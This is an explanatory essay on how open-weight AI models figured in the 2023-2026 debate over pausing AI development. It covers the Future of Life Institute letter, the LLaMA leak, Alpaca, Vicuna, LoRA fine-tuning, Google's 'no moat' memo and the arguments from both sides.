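# Open-weight AI releases in the debate over pausing AI, 2023 to 2026

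## What open weights are and what a pause would stop

Since March 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether it is possible to slow the development of artificial intelligence, and whether anyone should. Opponents of a pause cite AI models that the public can download as proof that stopping the leading companies would achieve nothing, because others would carry on. Advocates cite the same models as a reason to act early, because nobody can take a model back once it has been released. Both arguments depend on what a model consists of and what changes when a developer publishes one.

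### Weights and training

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights during training by adjusting them whenever the model gets an example wrong, across billions or trillions of examples. The final weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

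A model's weights are a file of learned numbers, usually called parameters. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). At one byte per number, the file is about 2.8 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running a model of that size takes a rack of specialised chips.

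Producing a model's weights is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage, pre-training, that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, to make it good at a particular job or to make it refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what pre-training does, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again, including to remove the refusals.

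In a related technique called distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, so it can work on models whose weights are secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But because distillation requires a stronger model, it cannot directly advance the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time.

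### Open and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its servers and sells or grants access, typically through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, fix a flaw for all users at once, or withdraw the model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the interface without handing over the weights.

An open-weight model has weights that the public can download. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, since most of their developers keep back the training data and code needed to rebuild them. James Landay of Stanford HAI distinguishes being able to run a model, which open weights allow, from being able to check how it was built, which they don't guarantee. This distinction matters a great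 deal to scientists but much less to the argument over a pause, because users can run and fine-tune a downloaded model whether or not its developer published anything else.

In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, described the effects of releasing a model's weights. Users can adapt the model far beyond what its developer intended, with much less money and skill than training a model takes. They can run it on their own machines, which protects their data and hides what they do with the model. The developer can no longer moderate use or "rescind access". The agency's example is Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

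Released weights cannot be fully recalled, because nobody can reach every copy, but their use can be limited. Hosting sites can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones who find a copy elsewhere. The largest models mostly run in commercial data centres, where, as the NTIA points out, legal demands are more effective than they are on a laptop. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Three of that document's eight contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights, so critics of openness are not the only people who make this point.

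### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, set off the argument with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model, which was then eight days old. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

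Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May. An early signatory was Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. He evidently saw no conflict between publishing weights and wanting a pause.

The letter proposed a narrow pause, and its drafters wrote that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, added that the pause would not affect other research or systems already on the market. A company could still have sold GPT-4, built smaller models, fine-tuned old ones and published weights. The letter does not mention open-weight models. Its closest reference is a request for watermarking to help "track model leaks", prompted by the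 leak of the weights of Meta's LLaMA earlier in March.

The letter's limit applied only to models stronger than GPT-4, so developers with weaker models were free to catch up. If the leading developers had paused, a rival could still have trained a model that matched GPT-4 and published its weights without breaking the letter's terms.

The proposed ceiling, "more powerful than GPT-4", is vague. The Future of Life Institute proposed to define it by the total amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers took as a fair proxy for a model's power. That choice also supported the institute's claim that the pause concerned only "a very small pool of actors". Its policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), reported that training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and that by one estimate GPT-4 had used about 700% more computation than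 the next closest model. The institute acknowledged that better chips and algorithms would lower these requirements, but still expected the most powerful systems to stay out of reach for all but the richest developers.

The Future of Life Institute said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but offered no figures. A few paragraphs earlier, it had granted that the governance work the letter called for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". By the institute's own account, then, a pause short enough to keep other countries from catching up would be too short to finish that work. It defended the pause as a way to channel political will and, in the words of the policy brief, "hold the moving target still" while governments laid foundations.

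### What the signatories expected

Few of the people who signed seem to have thought the pause would happen. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke personally with 21 people. They found that almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month halt. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway.

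Their reasons had to do with the letter's audience. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious" when each feared falling behind the rest. Benjamin Kuipers, another computer scientist, thought a pause unlikely because no company trusted the others to stop. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted the attention of regulators and said that a thousand signatures would change nothing without them. Joe Kwon would have been content with public attention to the risks "even if the moratorium failed". These are a few people who signed early and chose to reply, so their views can't be generalized to the many thousands who signed later. Still, their replies suggest that few early signatories would have been surprised by the charge that a pause was infeasible. That charge, if correct, is a stronger objection to the pause as a plan than to the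 letter as a way to get governments to act.

About seven months later, in the week President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Marketplace noted that the pause had not happened. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues later proposed a treaty with the same basic design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep the AI applications they already had. By 2026 many at the leading laboratories were asking instead for "pacing", which would deliberately limit the speed of frontier progress without halting it.

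Two remarks from the interviews hint at how open weights would divide people. Phillip Isola of MIT, a lifelong supporter of open-source technology, told Struckman and Kupiec that it was "deeply uncomfortable" even to think about whether developers should open-source such models. His discomfort is about what could happen after a release. Vardi, talking about phishing and public access to models like GPT-4, said "that horse has already left the stable". If extended from phishing to AI in general, his remark becomes an argument that a pause isn't worth attempting.

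### Two arguments from one premise

The case against a pause, which can go by the name of the infeasibility argument, runs as follows.

1. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them.
2. Developers who publish their weights would soon reach, or pass, a frontier at which the leaders had stopped.
3. No authority can bind all of those developers.

Therefore a pause by the leaders gains little. The capabilities they hold back arrive anyway, somewhat later and from someone else.

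The first premise establishes only that weights already released will stay available. Claims about future models need the second premise, for which the key quantity is the lag between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in the best open-weight one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts this lag at "only several months". If the lag is longer than the pause, the leading developers will still be ahead when they resume work, but if it is shorter, open developers will reach the ceiling during the pause. Under the 2023 letter, an open developer could reach GPT-4's level and stay within the terms, but passing it would mean defying the pause, and the third premise is about developers who do that.

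The irrevocability argument begins from the same place and goes the other way.

1. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for harmful ends.
3. Some future model will be capable enough for this to do grave damage, and its developer may not find that out until after the release.

Therefore control has to come earlier, before release or before training.

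The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2024 that release is "effectively irreversible" if someone later discovers a worrying capability. According to the NTIA, any restriction on weights therefore works best on models that are not yet widely available, but most research on what open models can do uses models that already are, so the evidence for a restriction may come too late.

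Disputes about how dangerous a release would be are usually about its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what closed models and other available tools, such as search engines, already allow. A dangerous model can add very little risk if equally dangerous ones are already in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each adds an acceptable amount.

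Intervening "earlier" can mean controlling models before release or pausing their training. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked the US Senate to require testing of advanced open-weight systems in secure environments, and to hold developers responsible for making reasonable efforts to stop others from retraining their models for crime. These controls would apply before release and would not stop anyone from training a model. To argue from there for a pause, an advocate must add that trained weights will not stay in the developer's control, because the developer will publish them, an employee will leak them, or an intruder will steal them. The conclusion that the safe time to intervene is before the weights exist depends on that claim.

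Some of these claims are technical. Engineers can test whether a file can be recalled and whether fine-tuning removes safeguards. The third premise of the infeasibility argument is political, because it concerns what governments can agree on and enforce, and no benchmark can settle that. The second premise of that argument is mixed. How fast a follower can catch up depends partly on chips, algorithms and distillation, but someone must also keep paying for the training runs and choose to give the results away. The third premise of the irrevocability argument is also mixed, since tests can measure a capability but not how much risk a society should accept.

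The two camps can agree completely about the technology and still disagree about whether any authority could bind the developers who would otherwise publish their weights. Control before release requires such an authority, and according to the infeasibility argument, there is none. If that is right, advocates of early control have described a real danger but proposed a remedy nobody can apply. If it is wrong, a pause could cover open developers too, and the claim that they would overtake the leaders is much weaker.

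## The LLaMA leak and the claim that a pause came too late

Less than three weeks before the date on the pause letter, someone posted the weights of LLaMA, Meta's newest language model, for anyone to download. Students and hobbyists then made adapted versions that cost a few hundred dollars each, and their results became the main early evidence for the claim that a pause came too late.

### A restricted release that lasted a week

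Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes a noncommercial licence, with access granted "on a case-by-case basis" to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Approved applicants received the weights themselves rather than access to a model on Meta's servers, so keeping LLaMA private depended on none of them passing on their copy.

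That arrangement failed within seven days. On 3 March, a copy of LLaMA appeared on BitTorrent via the forum 4chan. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, attributed the leak to an unknown person Meta had given access to. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cited Reddit users who said that Meta had approved applicants without asking them much. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta said it would continue its open research practices despite the leak.

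The leaked model was very good for its size. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on most benchmarks. The leaked model was also a base model, which means it continued whatever text a user typed and had not been trained to follow or refuse instructions.

According to The Decoder, the hardware for the largest versions was still beyond an ordinary hobbyist. But hobbyists could run the smallest version almost at once. Programmers stored each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, a technique called quantization, which loses some accuracy but shrinks the 7-billion-parameter model from about 13 gigabytes to under 4. The open-source developer Simon Willison logged the results as they came in, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. Over the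 weekend of 11 March, someone ran the model on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, at ten seconds per token (a word or a piece of one). By 14 March, it was producing a token every second on an old Pixel 5 phone.

### Alpaca

On 13 March a team at Stanford showed how little time and money it took to turn the base model into something like a chatbot. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. The team used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT, to generate 52,000 more, and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them. Generating the data cost less than $500. The training took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips of the time, and cost less than $100.

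The five student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This was a small test judged by the people who built Alpaca, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that it was limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca invented facts more often than text-davinci-003 did, for example by wrongly giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

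The *Alpaca* team published the data and the training recipe but asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. They later took down their public demo because of hosting costs and what they called inadequate content filters, but by then anyone could repeat the work. In a LessWrong discussion of the project, one commenter quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI development: "I don't think people realize what a big deal it is".

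### How one person can adapt a large model

Stanford's run needed eight data-centre chips because it adjusted all of the model's weights. Almost two years earlier, *LoRA*, a Microsoft paper by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), had described low-rank adaptation, the method that let one person do such work on a gaming computer.

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by grids of weights called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns small corrections to some of the matrices.

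1. Freeze the original matrix, W.
2. Place two thin matrices beside it. The first, A, reduces the input to a handful of numbers, and the second, B, expands that handful back to full length. The size of the handful is the rank.
3. Add the correction to the original result, so that an input x now produces Wx + BAx.
4. Set B to zero, so that the model starts out exactly as it was, and then train only A and B on the new examples.
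5. When training ends, add BA to W. The adapted model runs as fast as the original.

In the smallest LLaMA, each matrix that LoRA usually corrects has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B each have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, which makes 65,536 to train per matrix, one for every 256 in the original. Hu and colleagues typically corrected two matrices per layer. Doing the same across this model's 32 layers means training 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers, about 0.06% of the model's 6.7 billion. At two bytes each, they fit in a file of roughly 8 megabytes, small enough to email.

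Hu and colleagues guessed that such a small correction would be enough because teaching a trained model a new task means moving its weights in only a few independent directions, and their tests supported this. On GPT-3, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning while training about one ten-thousandth as many parameters. The file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

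That last figure didn't fall further because the original model has to stay in memory while its correction is trained. LoRA greatly reduces the resources needed to change an existing model, but not those needed to create one. In 2021 few outsiders had a model worth changing, and the leak gave them one. The method is still in use. *BaLoRA*, a paper from May 2026, builds a new variant on the same frozen weights and pair of small matrices.

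### The "no moat" memo

The most influential reading of these events was a memo by an unnamed Google researcher. It surfaced on a public Discord server, and the newsletter SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, said they had verified that the memo was authentic but disagreed with it.

In business, a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. The memo's author thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, because open developers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. PaLM, Google's biggest language model, had 540 billion parameters.

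The author argued that many quick improvements to a small model should eventually overtake a large one. A LoRA update costs about $100 and takes less than a day, so almost anyone with an idea can make one. Updates also build on each other. One person can teach the model to follow instructions, another can add dialogue, and a third can add tool use. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch loses all these gains. The author thought the most important thing to come out of Alpaca was a follow-up by a programmer named Eric Wang, who used LoRA to do the same training within hours on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

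The memo advises a company about its products and never discusses a pause. But if, as it argues, cheap updates to small models can catch up with the frontier, then halting giant training runs would not halt progress, which would continue on laptops with weights that were already public. This is a much more serious objection to a pause than the leak itself, and it depends entirely on whether the small models really were catching up.

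The evidence that open models were catching up was mostly a chart, which Willison (2023) describes in *Leaked Google document*. The chart gives LLaMA-13B a score of 68%, Alpaca-13B 76%, Vicuna-13B 92%, Google's Bard 93% and ChatGPT 100%. Its labels show that the three open models came out "2 weeks apart" and then "1 week apart".

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced a model that students and faculty at several universities had made by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, which users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300. To evaluate the model, they wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help, ten in each of eight categories, then showed GPT-4 two models' answers side by side and had it score each answer out of ten. In the comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

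LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. Vicuna's own total varied from 638 to 704 depending on which rival's answers GPT-4 graded alongside it, so scores from different pairings are not directly comparable. Every comparison in LMSYS's table includes Vicuna, so the 68% for LLaMA comes from multiplying two ratios, LLaMA's score over Vicuna's and Vicuna's over ChatGPT's (513/694 × 638/693), rather than from a direct comparison with ChatGPT. The scale also does not separate good models from bad ones very well if a base model that nobody has trained to answer questions gets 68% of ChatGPT's score.

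The memo also misdates Vicuna's release, placing it on 19 March, six days after Alpaca. LMSYS's announcement is dated 30 March, 17 days after Alpaca and a day after the pause letter made the news.

The memo's $100, like Vicuna's $300, covers only fine-tuning. Vicuna's fine-tuning used eight chips for a day, or 192 chip-hours. Touvron and colleagues report that training LLaMA-13B took 135,168 chip-hours, about 700 times as many. At the price Stanford paid, at most about $4 per chip-hour, the base model would have cost around half a million dollars. Meta used 2,048 chips for roughly five months to develop the whole LLaMA family, which would have cost about $30 million at the same price. The memo therefore compared the cost of a whole model at Google with the cost of fine-tuning a model that Meta had already paid to train.

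### What the imitators copied

Alpaca and Vicuna were early cases of distillation, since both learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Researchers at the time often called this imitation when the stronger model was someone else's closed product. Later in May, a group at Berkeley tested how much of the stronger model's ability imitation transferred. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) cited the memo as an example of the belief the group wanted to check. Seven of the eight researchers had built Koala, another LLaMA-based chatbot, which the memo had listed as proof that people could not tell an open model from ChatGPT.

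Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversation and evaluated the results in two ways. First, about 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On that measure the memo appears right, and Gudibande and colleagues said the result surprised them at first.

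The second evaluation used standard benchmarks of knowledge and coding. The broad imitation models did no better on these than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT conversations didn't help. The percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, show this pattern. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
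| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT-written factual questions with answers | 22 | 27 |

The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked about two methods of machine learning, the imitator produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or time could easily miss such errors. When Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', which is a good reason to distrust the 92% figure.

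A larger base model did raise the benchmark scores. This weakens the memo's argument, because it suggests that the base model limits what cheap fine-tuning can achieve, and that someone must pay for better pre-training to raise that limit. Large pre-training runs are what the pause letter proposed to stop.

Gudibande and colleagues tested only the simplest kind of imitation and noted that using ChatGPT to give a model feedback, rather than examples to copy, might work better. They also couldn't rule out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on some of the test questions. Developers have since got far more out of distillation, usually with much stronger base models, so the finding applies to 2023 rather than to distillation in general. Still, it was the best evidence available that spring, and it went against the memo.

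In the last row of the table, LLaMA-13B closed seven of the eleven points separating it from ChatGPT after training on about 6,000 relevant examples. Someone who wants one narrow skill from an open model, rather than everything ChatGPT can do, may therefore get most of that skill with a small dataset. This is a reason to worry about what people will do with released weights, but it doesn't support the claim that a pause is futile.

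### "The genie's already out of the bottle"

Critics of the pause letter began saying it was too late the day after the letter made the news, a month before the memo came out. Fast Company Middle East's *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?* opened by saying that "the genie's already out of the bottle". Its writer, Mark Sullivan, was referring first to GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling to developers for use in their own apps. He later added that open-source models might speed the technology's spread. Tim Hwang, head of the data company FiscalNote, used the same image to Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*: "It's hard to put the genie back in the bottle at this point". Hwang's reason was the tens of billions of dollars at stake between the largest companies, not downloadable weights. The phrase was thus used for at least three arguments,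 about products already on sale, commercial competition and open models.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who had signed the letter, answered Sullivan, "Is it too late to do something about climate?" He thought people should have acted thirty years earlier, and that waiting makes acting harder and the damage greater. The comparison works for models that nobody has trained yet, which were the subject of the letter, but not for LLaMA, since acting later can't undo the release of a file.

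The letter proposed pausing only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which settles the claim about open models, because LLaMA was well below that limit. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Touvron and colleagues reported 63.4% for the largest LLaMA, and 68.9% after a little training on instructions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. The best leaked model was therefore slightly weaker on this test than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already made available to the public in ChatGPT. The pause would not have applied to either model, or to anything that the Stanford students and the Vicuna team did.

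The leak proved something narrower. A model does not stay private when its developer gives complete copies to a long list of researchers, because any one of them can leak it. Once the weights are out, they spread, and people adapt them faster and more cheaply than most experts had expected. This strongly supports the claim that nobody can recall released weights, which both sides of the argument rely on. The leak is weaker evidence about models whose developers never hand out copies, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI sold access to throughout that spring without its weights appearing on BitTorrent.

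The leak did not prove that outsiders could train a frontier model. Meta, one of the richest technology companies in the world, had trained LLaMA, and the open developers modified it without training a comparable model themselves. The memo's timeline lists one family of models trained from scratch, which the chip company Cerebras released on 28 March. Its author praised those models for beating other copies of GPT-3, a model from 2020. If Meta and the other leading companies had paused, someone else would have had to train the next strong base model.

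By June the Technology Innovation Institute, which is backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that some researchers rated above LLaMA. Falcon is better evidence for the critics than the leak is, because the institute trained it independently, though it too was far from GPT-4. It took roughly three years, much longer than the proposed six-month pause, for a model that outperformed GPT-3 and ran on a single chip to become available. Later measurements put open models only months behind closed ones, and the serious argument that open models would defeat a pause is based on those measurements.

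The objection that many uses of AI don't require the most advanced models still stands. *Thoughts on AI safety* (Willison, 2023), a post from 10 April by the developer who had logged LLaMA's spread, contains the suggestion that "maybe we don't need the cutting-edge for a lot of things". Willison guessed that any model able to summarise text decently could also use a calculator or a search engine, and so make a capable assistant on a laptop. Harmful uses don't always require the most advanced models either. A romance scammer doesn't need GPT-4, so a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would not hinder the scammer. This is a fair objection that the letter addressed the wrong problem, but it doesn't show that the letter's aim was unachievable. Willison leaned towards openness but was unsure about it, asking, "What if the risks of misuse outweigh the benefits of openness?"

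The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, took the leak as a reason for tighter control. The recommendations in its policy brief, published on 12 April, included measures "to prevent and track AI model leaks".

### The senators' letter to Meta

Two US senators drew a similar conclusion. On 6 June Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They treated the spread of LLaMA as the result of a decision that Meta could have made differently, whereas critics of the pause had treated it as almost beyond anyone's control. The senators wrote that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably", and that Meta should have known this would happen given how little it had done to protect the model.

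They conceded that open models let more people find and fix flaws, and that closed ones could leave the field to a few large firms. But they thought that, for the time being, a company could update and control a centralised model more effectively when people abused it. As an example, they reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. OpenAI could have corrected ChatGPT if it had written the note, but Meta could not correct the copies of LLaMA already in circulation.

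The senators' letter is less accurate about Alpaca. They said that Stanford had taken it down for giving incorrect and troubling answers, but Taori and colleagues had taken down only the demo. Their recipe was still public, which would have supported the senators' point better than the claim they made.

The senators gave Meta until 15 June to answer their questions, which were mostly about what it had done before the release. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, whether it had considered offering access through an interface or in a restricted environment on its own machines, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to release at all. The senators followed the irrevocability argument as far as the conclusion that control has to come before release, but they did not take the further step of asking Meta to stop training models, nor did they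 ask it to recall LLaMA.

Most of the reactions VentureBeat collected were hostile. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" and expected Congress to pressure the platforms that host open models, so that it could regulate open source without passing a law. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. The only evidence he offered was the timing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee three weeks earlier that he supported a new AI agency.

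Others disputed the substance. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was reproducing LLaMA's training data for open use, had earlier helped to build a widely used spam filter. He said spammers would not bother with language models because they had far cheaper ways to write spam. This argument about marginal risk was reasonable for spam in 2023, but it doesn't apply to the personalised fraud in the senators' example. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam but did not think the release "an unacceptable risk", since the models were smaller and less capable than the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That limited capability also undermines the "too late" argument, because LLaMA was too weak to show that a pause above GPT-4 would fail.

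Manning added that the leak had made little difference to the spread of language models, since the United Arab Emirates had released the Falcon model anyway. William Falcon, who is unrelated to the model, asked what the US government could do about that: "Tell the UAE they can't make the model public?" The senators' approach worked only on companies that Congress could summon, and their letter does not mention developers in other countries.

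Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told Meta's staff that week that the company was still committed to open science. In July Meta released Llama 2, this time under a licence that allowed most businesses to use it.

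## Open development proposed as the alternative to a pause

Other critics thought the pause letter proposed the wrong remedy, regardless of its timing. They argued that AI would be safer if more people could inspect it, run it and build on it. The first of them made this argument on the day the letter appeared in the news.

1. Control of advanced AI by a few companies or governments is itself a serious danger.
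2. People find and fix a model's flaws sooner when many outsiders can examine and modify it.
3. Wide access to capable models helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

Therefore it is safer to develop AI in the open than to stop developing it.

All three premises support publishing models. They count against a pause only if halting the training of stronger models would also concentrate power or make flaws harder to find. Advocates of openness have given this condition much less attention than the premises.

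### LAION's petition

LAION, a German nonprofit that builds open datasets and models, published its answer to the pause letter on 29 March 2023. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a publicly funded research facility modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The facility would have at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models, and would be accountable to democratically elected institutions. JUWELS, one of Europe's largest supercomputers, had about 4,000 such chips, according to Hahn in *Open-source AI*, and Meta had used 2,048 to develop LLaMA.

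The facility would give researchers open models of GPT-4's class along with the training data, so they could study what the models had learned. Christoph Schuhmann, one of LAION's founders, told Hahn that it would be risky for humanity to depend on opaque products from a few corporations, which can change a model without telling their customers. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, thought the pause letter's fear of losing control to algorithms was misplaced, because algorithms have no intentions or instinct for power, whereas their makers have both "in abundance".

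Schuhmann and colleagues called the pause "understandable but untenable", because companies and states would carry on "in the dark" while public researchers lost the chance to check their work. If that is right, a pause would stop only the people who publish. But the pause letter had asked for a halt that outsiders could verify, and the petition doesn't explain how anyone would hide a training run as large as GPT-4's.

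The 2023 pause would also have allowed most of LAION's plan. An open copy of GPT-4 was within the letter's limit, and no group of governments could have built a facility of that size in six months. Other developers could have started to catch up while the leading companies paused, so a short pause would probably have spread power, if it affected power at all. The argument that a pause concentrates power is stronger against a long pause enforced by governments, because some authority would have to decide who may train which models, and it could abuse that power or favour the companies it already knows.

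Some critics argue both that a pause would entrench the leading developers and that it would be futile because others would overtake them. Open developers can't support both objections, since the leaders would lose power if open developers overtook them, and a pause wouldn't fail on their account if they couldn't. The objections are consistent only if the developers who overtake the leaders are secretive companies or states. LAION did fear that, but models that anyone can download are poor evidence for it.

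LAION's petition proposed safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where experts would do high-risk work under democratic regulation. In *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), Open Future welcomed the idea that governments should build public alternatives to commercial AI as well as regulate and possibly curb it. A month later, in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), LAION asked the European Parliament to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed ones. It again asked for public supercomputers, where researchers could study open models "under controlled conditions with public oversight".

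### LeCun and Ng

On 7 April 2023, two of the best-known AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, held an online event titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ng had founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Both thought human-level AI was decades away, and much of their case depended on that. LeCun compared planning for its safety to designing seat belts before anyone had invented the car. Ng doubted six months would matter in a fifty-year project. He also thought competing companies and countries would never agree to slow down, and that a pause imposed by law would be even worse.

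LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone, because research produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. But he also described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development and no longer research. The pause letter was about GPT-4's successors, so by LeCun's description a pause would mostly have stopped work he was willing to see governments regulate.

Neither LeCun nor Ng worried much about concentrated power. When an audience member asked whether a few companies would end up owning the most advanced models, LeCun said no. Ng was slightly concerned but thought LLaMA and its rivals had made the field very competitive. LeCun expected OpenAI's lead to be short because most of the ideas in its products came from research published elsewhere. Both men expected competition to provide the openness that LAION thought needed an enormous public investment.

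One of Ng's arguments counts against open models. Some supporters of the pause had cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Ng thought those rules were right because no government can shut off a pathogen that has escaped. He saw AI as different because governments can make companies shut down their servers. That would work for GPT-4, but not for LLaMA, whose release Ng praised in the same conversation. By his own test, published weights are like an escaped pathogen in that nobody can recall them, though how much harm they can do is a separate question.

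### Members of both camps

Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed the pause letter, but within weeks others connected with the company backed LAION's petition, the best-known alternative to a pause. Hahn lists David Ha, Stability AI's head of strategy, and Robin Rombach, the main author of Stable Diffusion, among the petition's supporters. Stable Diffusion, the company's open image generator, had been trained on LAION's data.

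Mostaque's signature is weak evidence of his views, since at least one other early signatory disagreed with most of the letter. It does show that someone who published weights could still publicly support a pause. The letter would also have let Stability AI keep releasing all the models it already had.

The two sides also overlapped on the first premise, that closed control is dangerous. Asked why his old friend Yoshua Bengio had signed the pause letter, LeCun said that Bengio saw a danger in companies controlling the technology for profit and disliked secrecy in research, a dislike LeCun shared. If LeCun described Bengio correctly, Bengio called for a pause out of the same fear of concentrated power that led LAION to ask for 100,000 chips.

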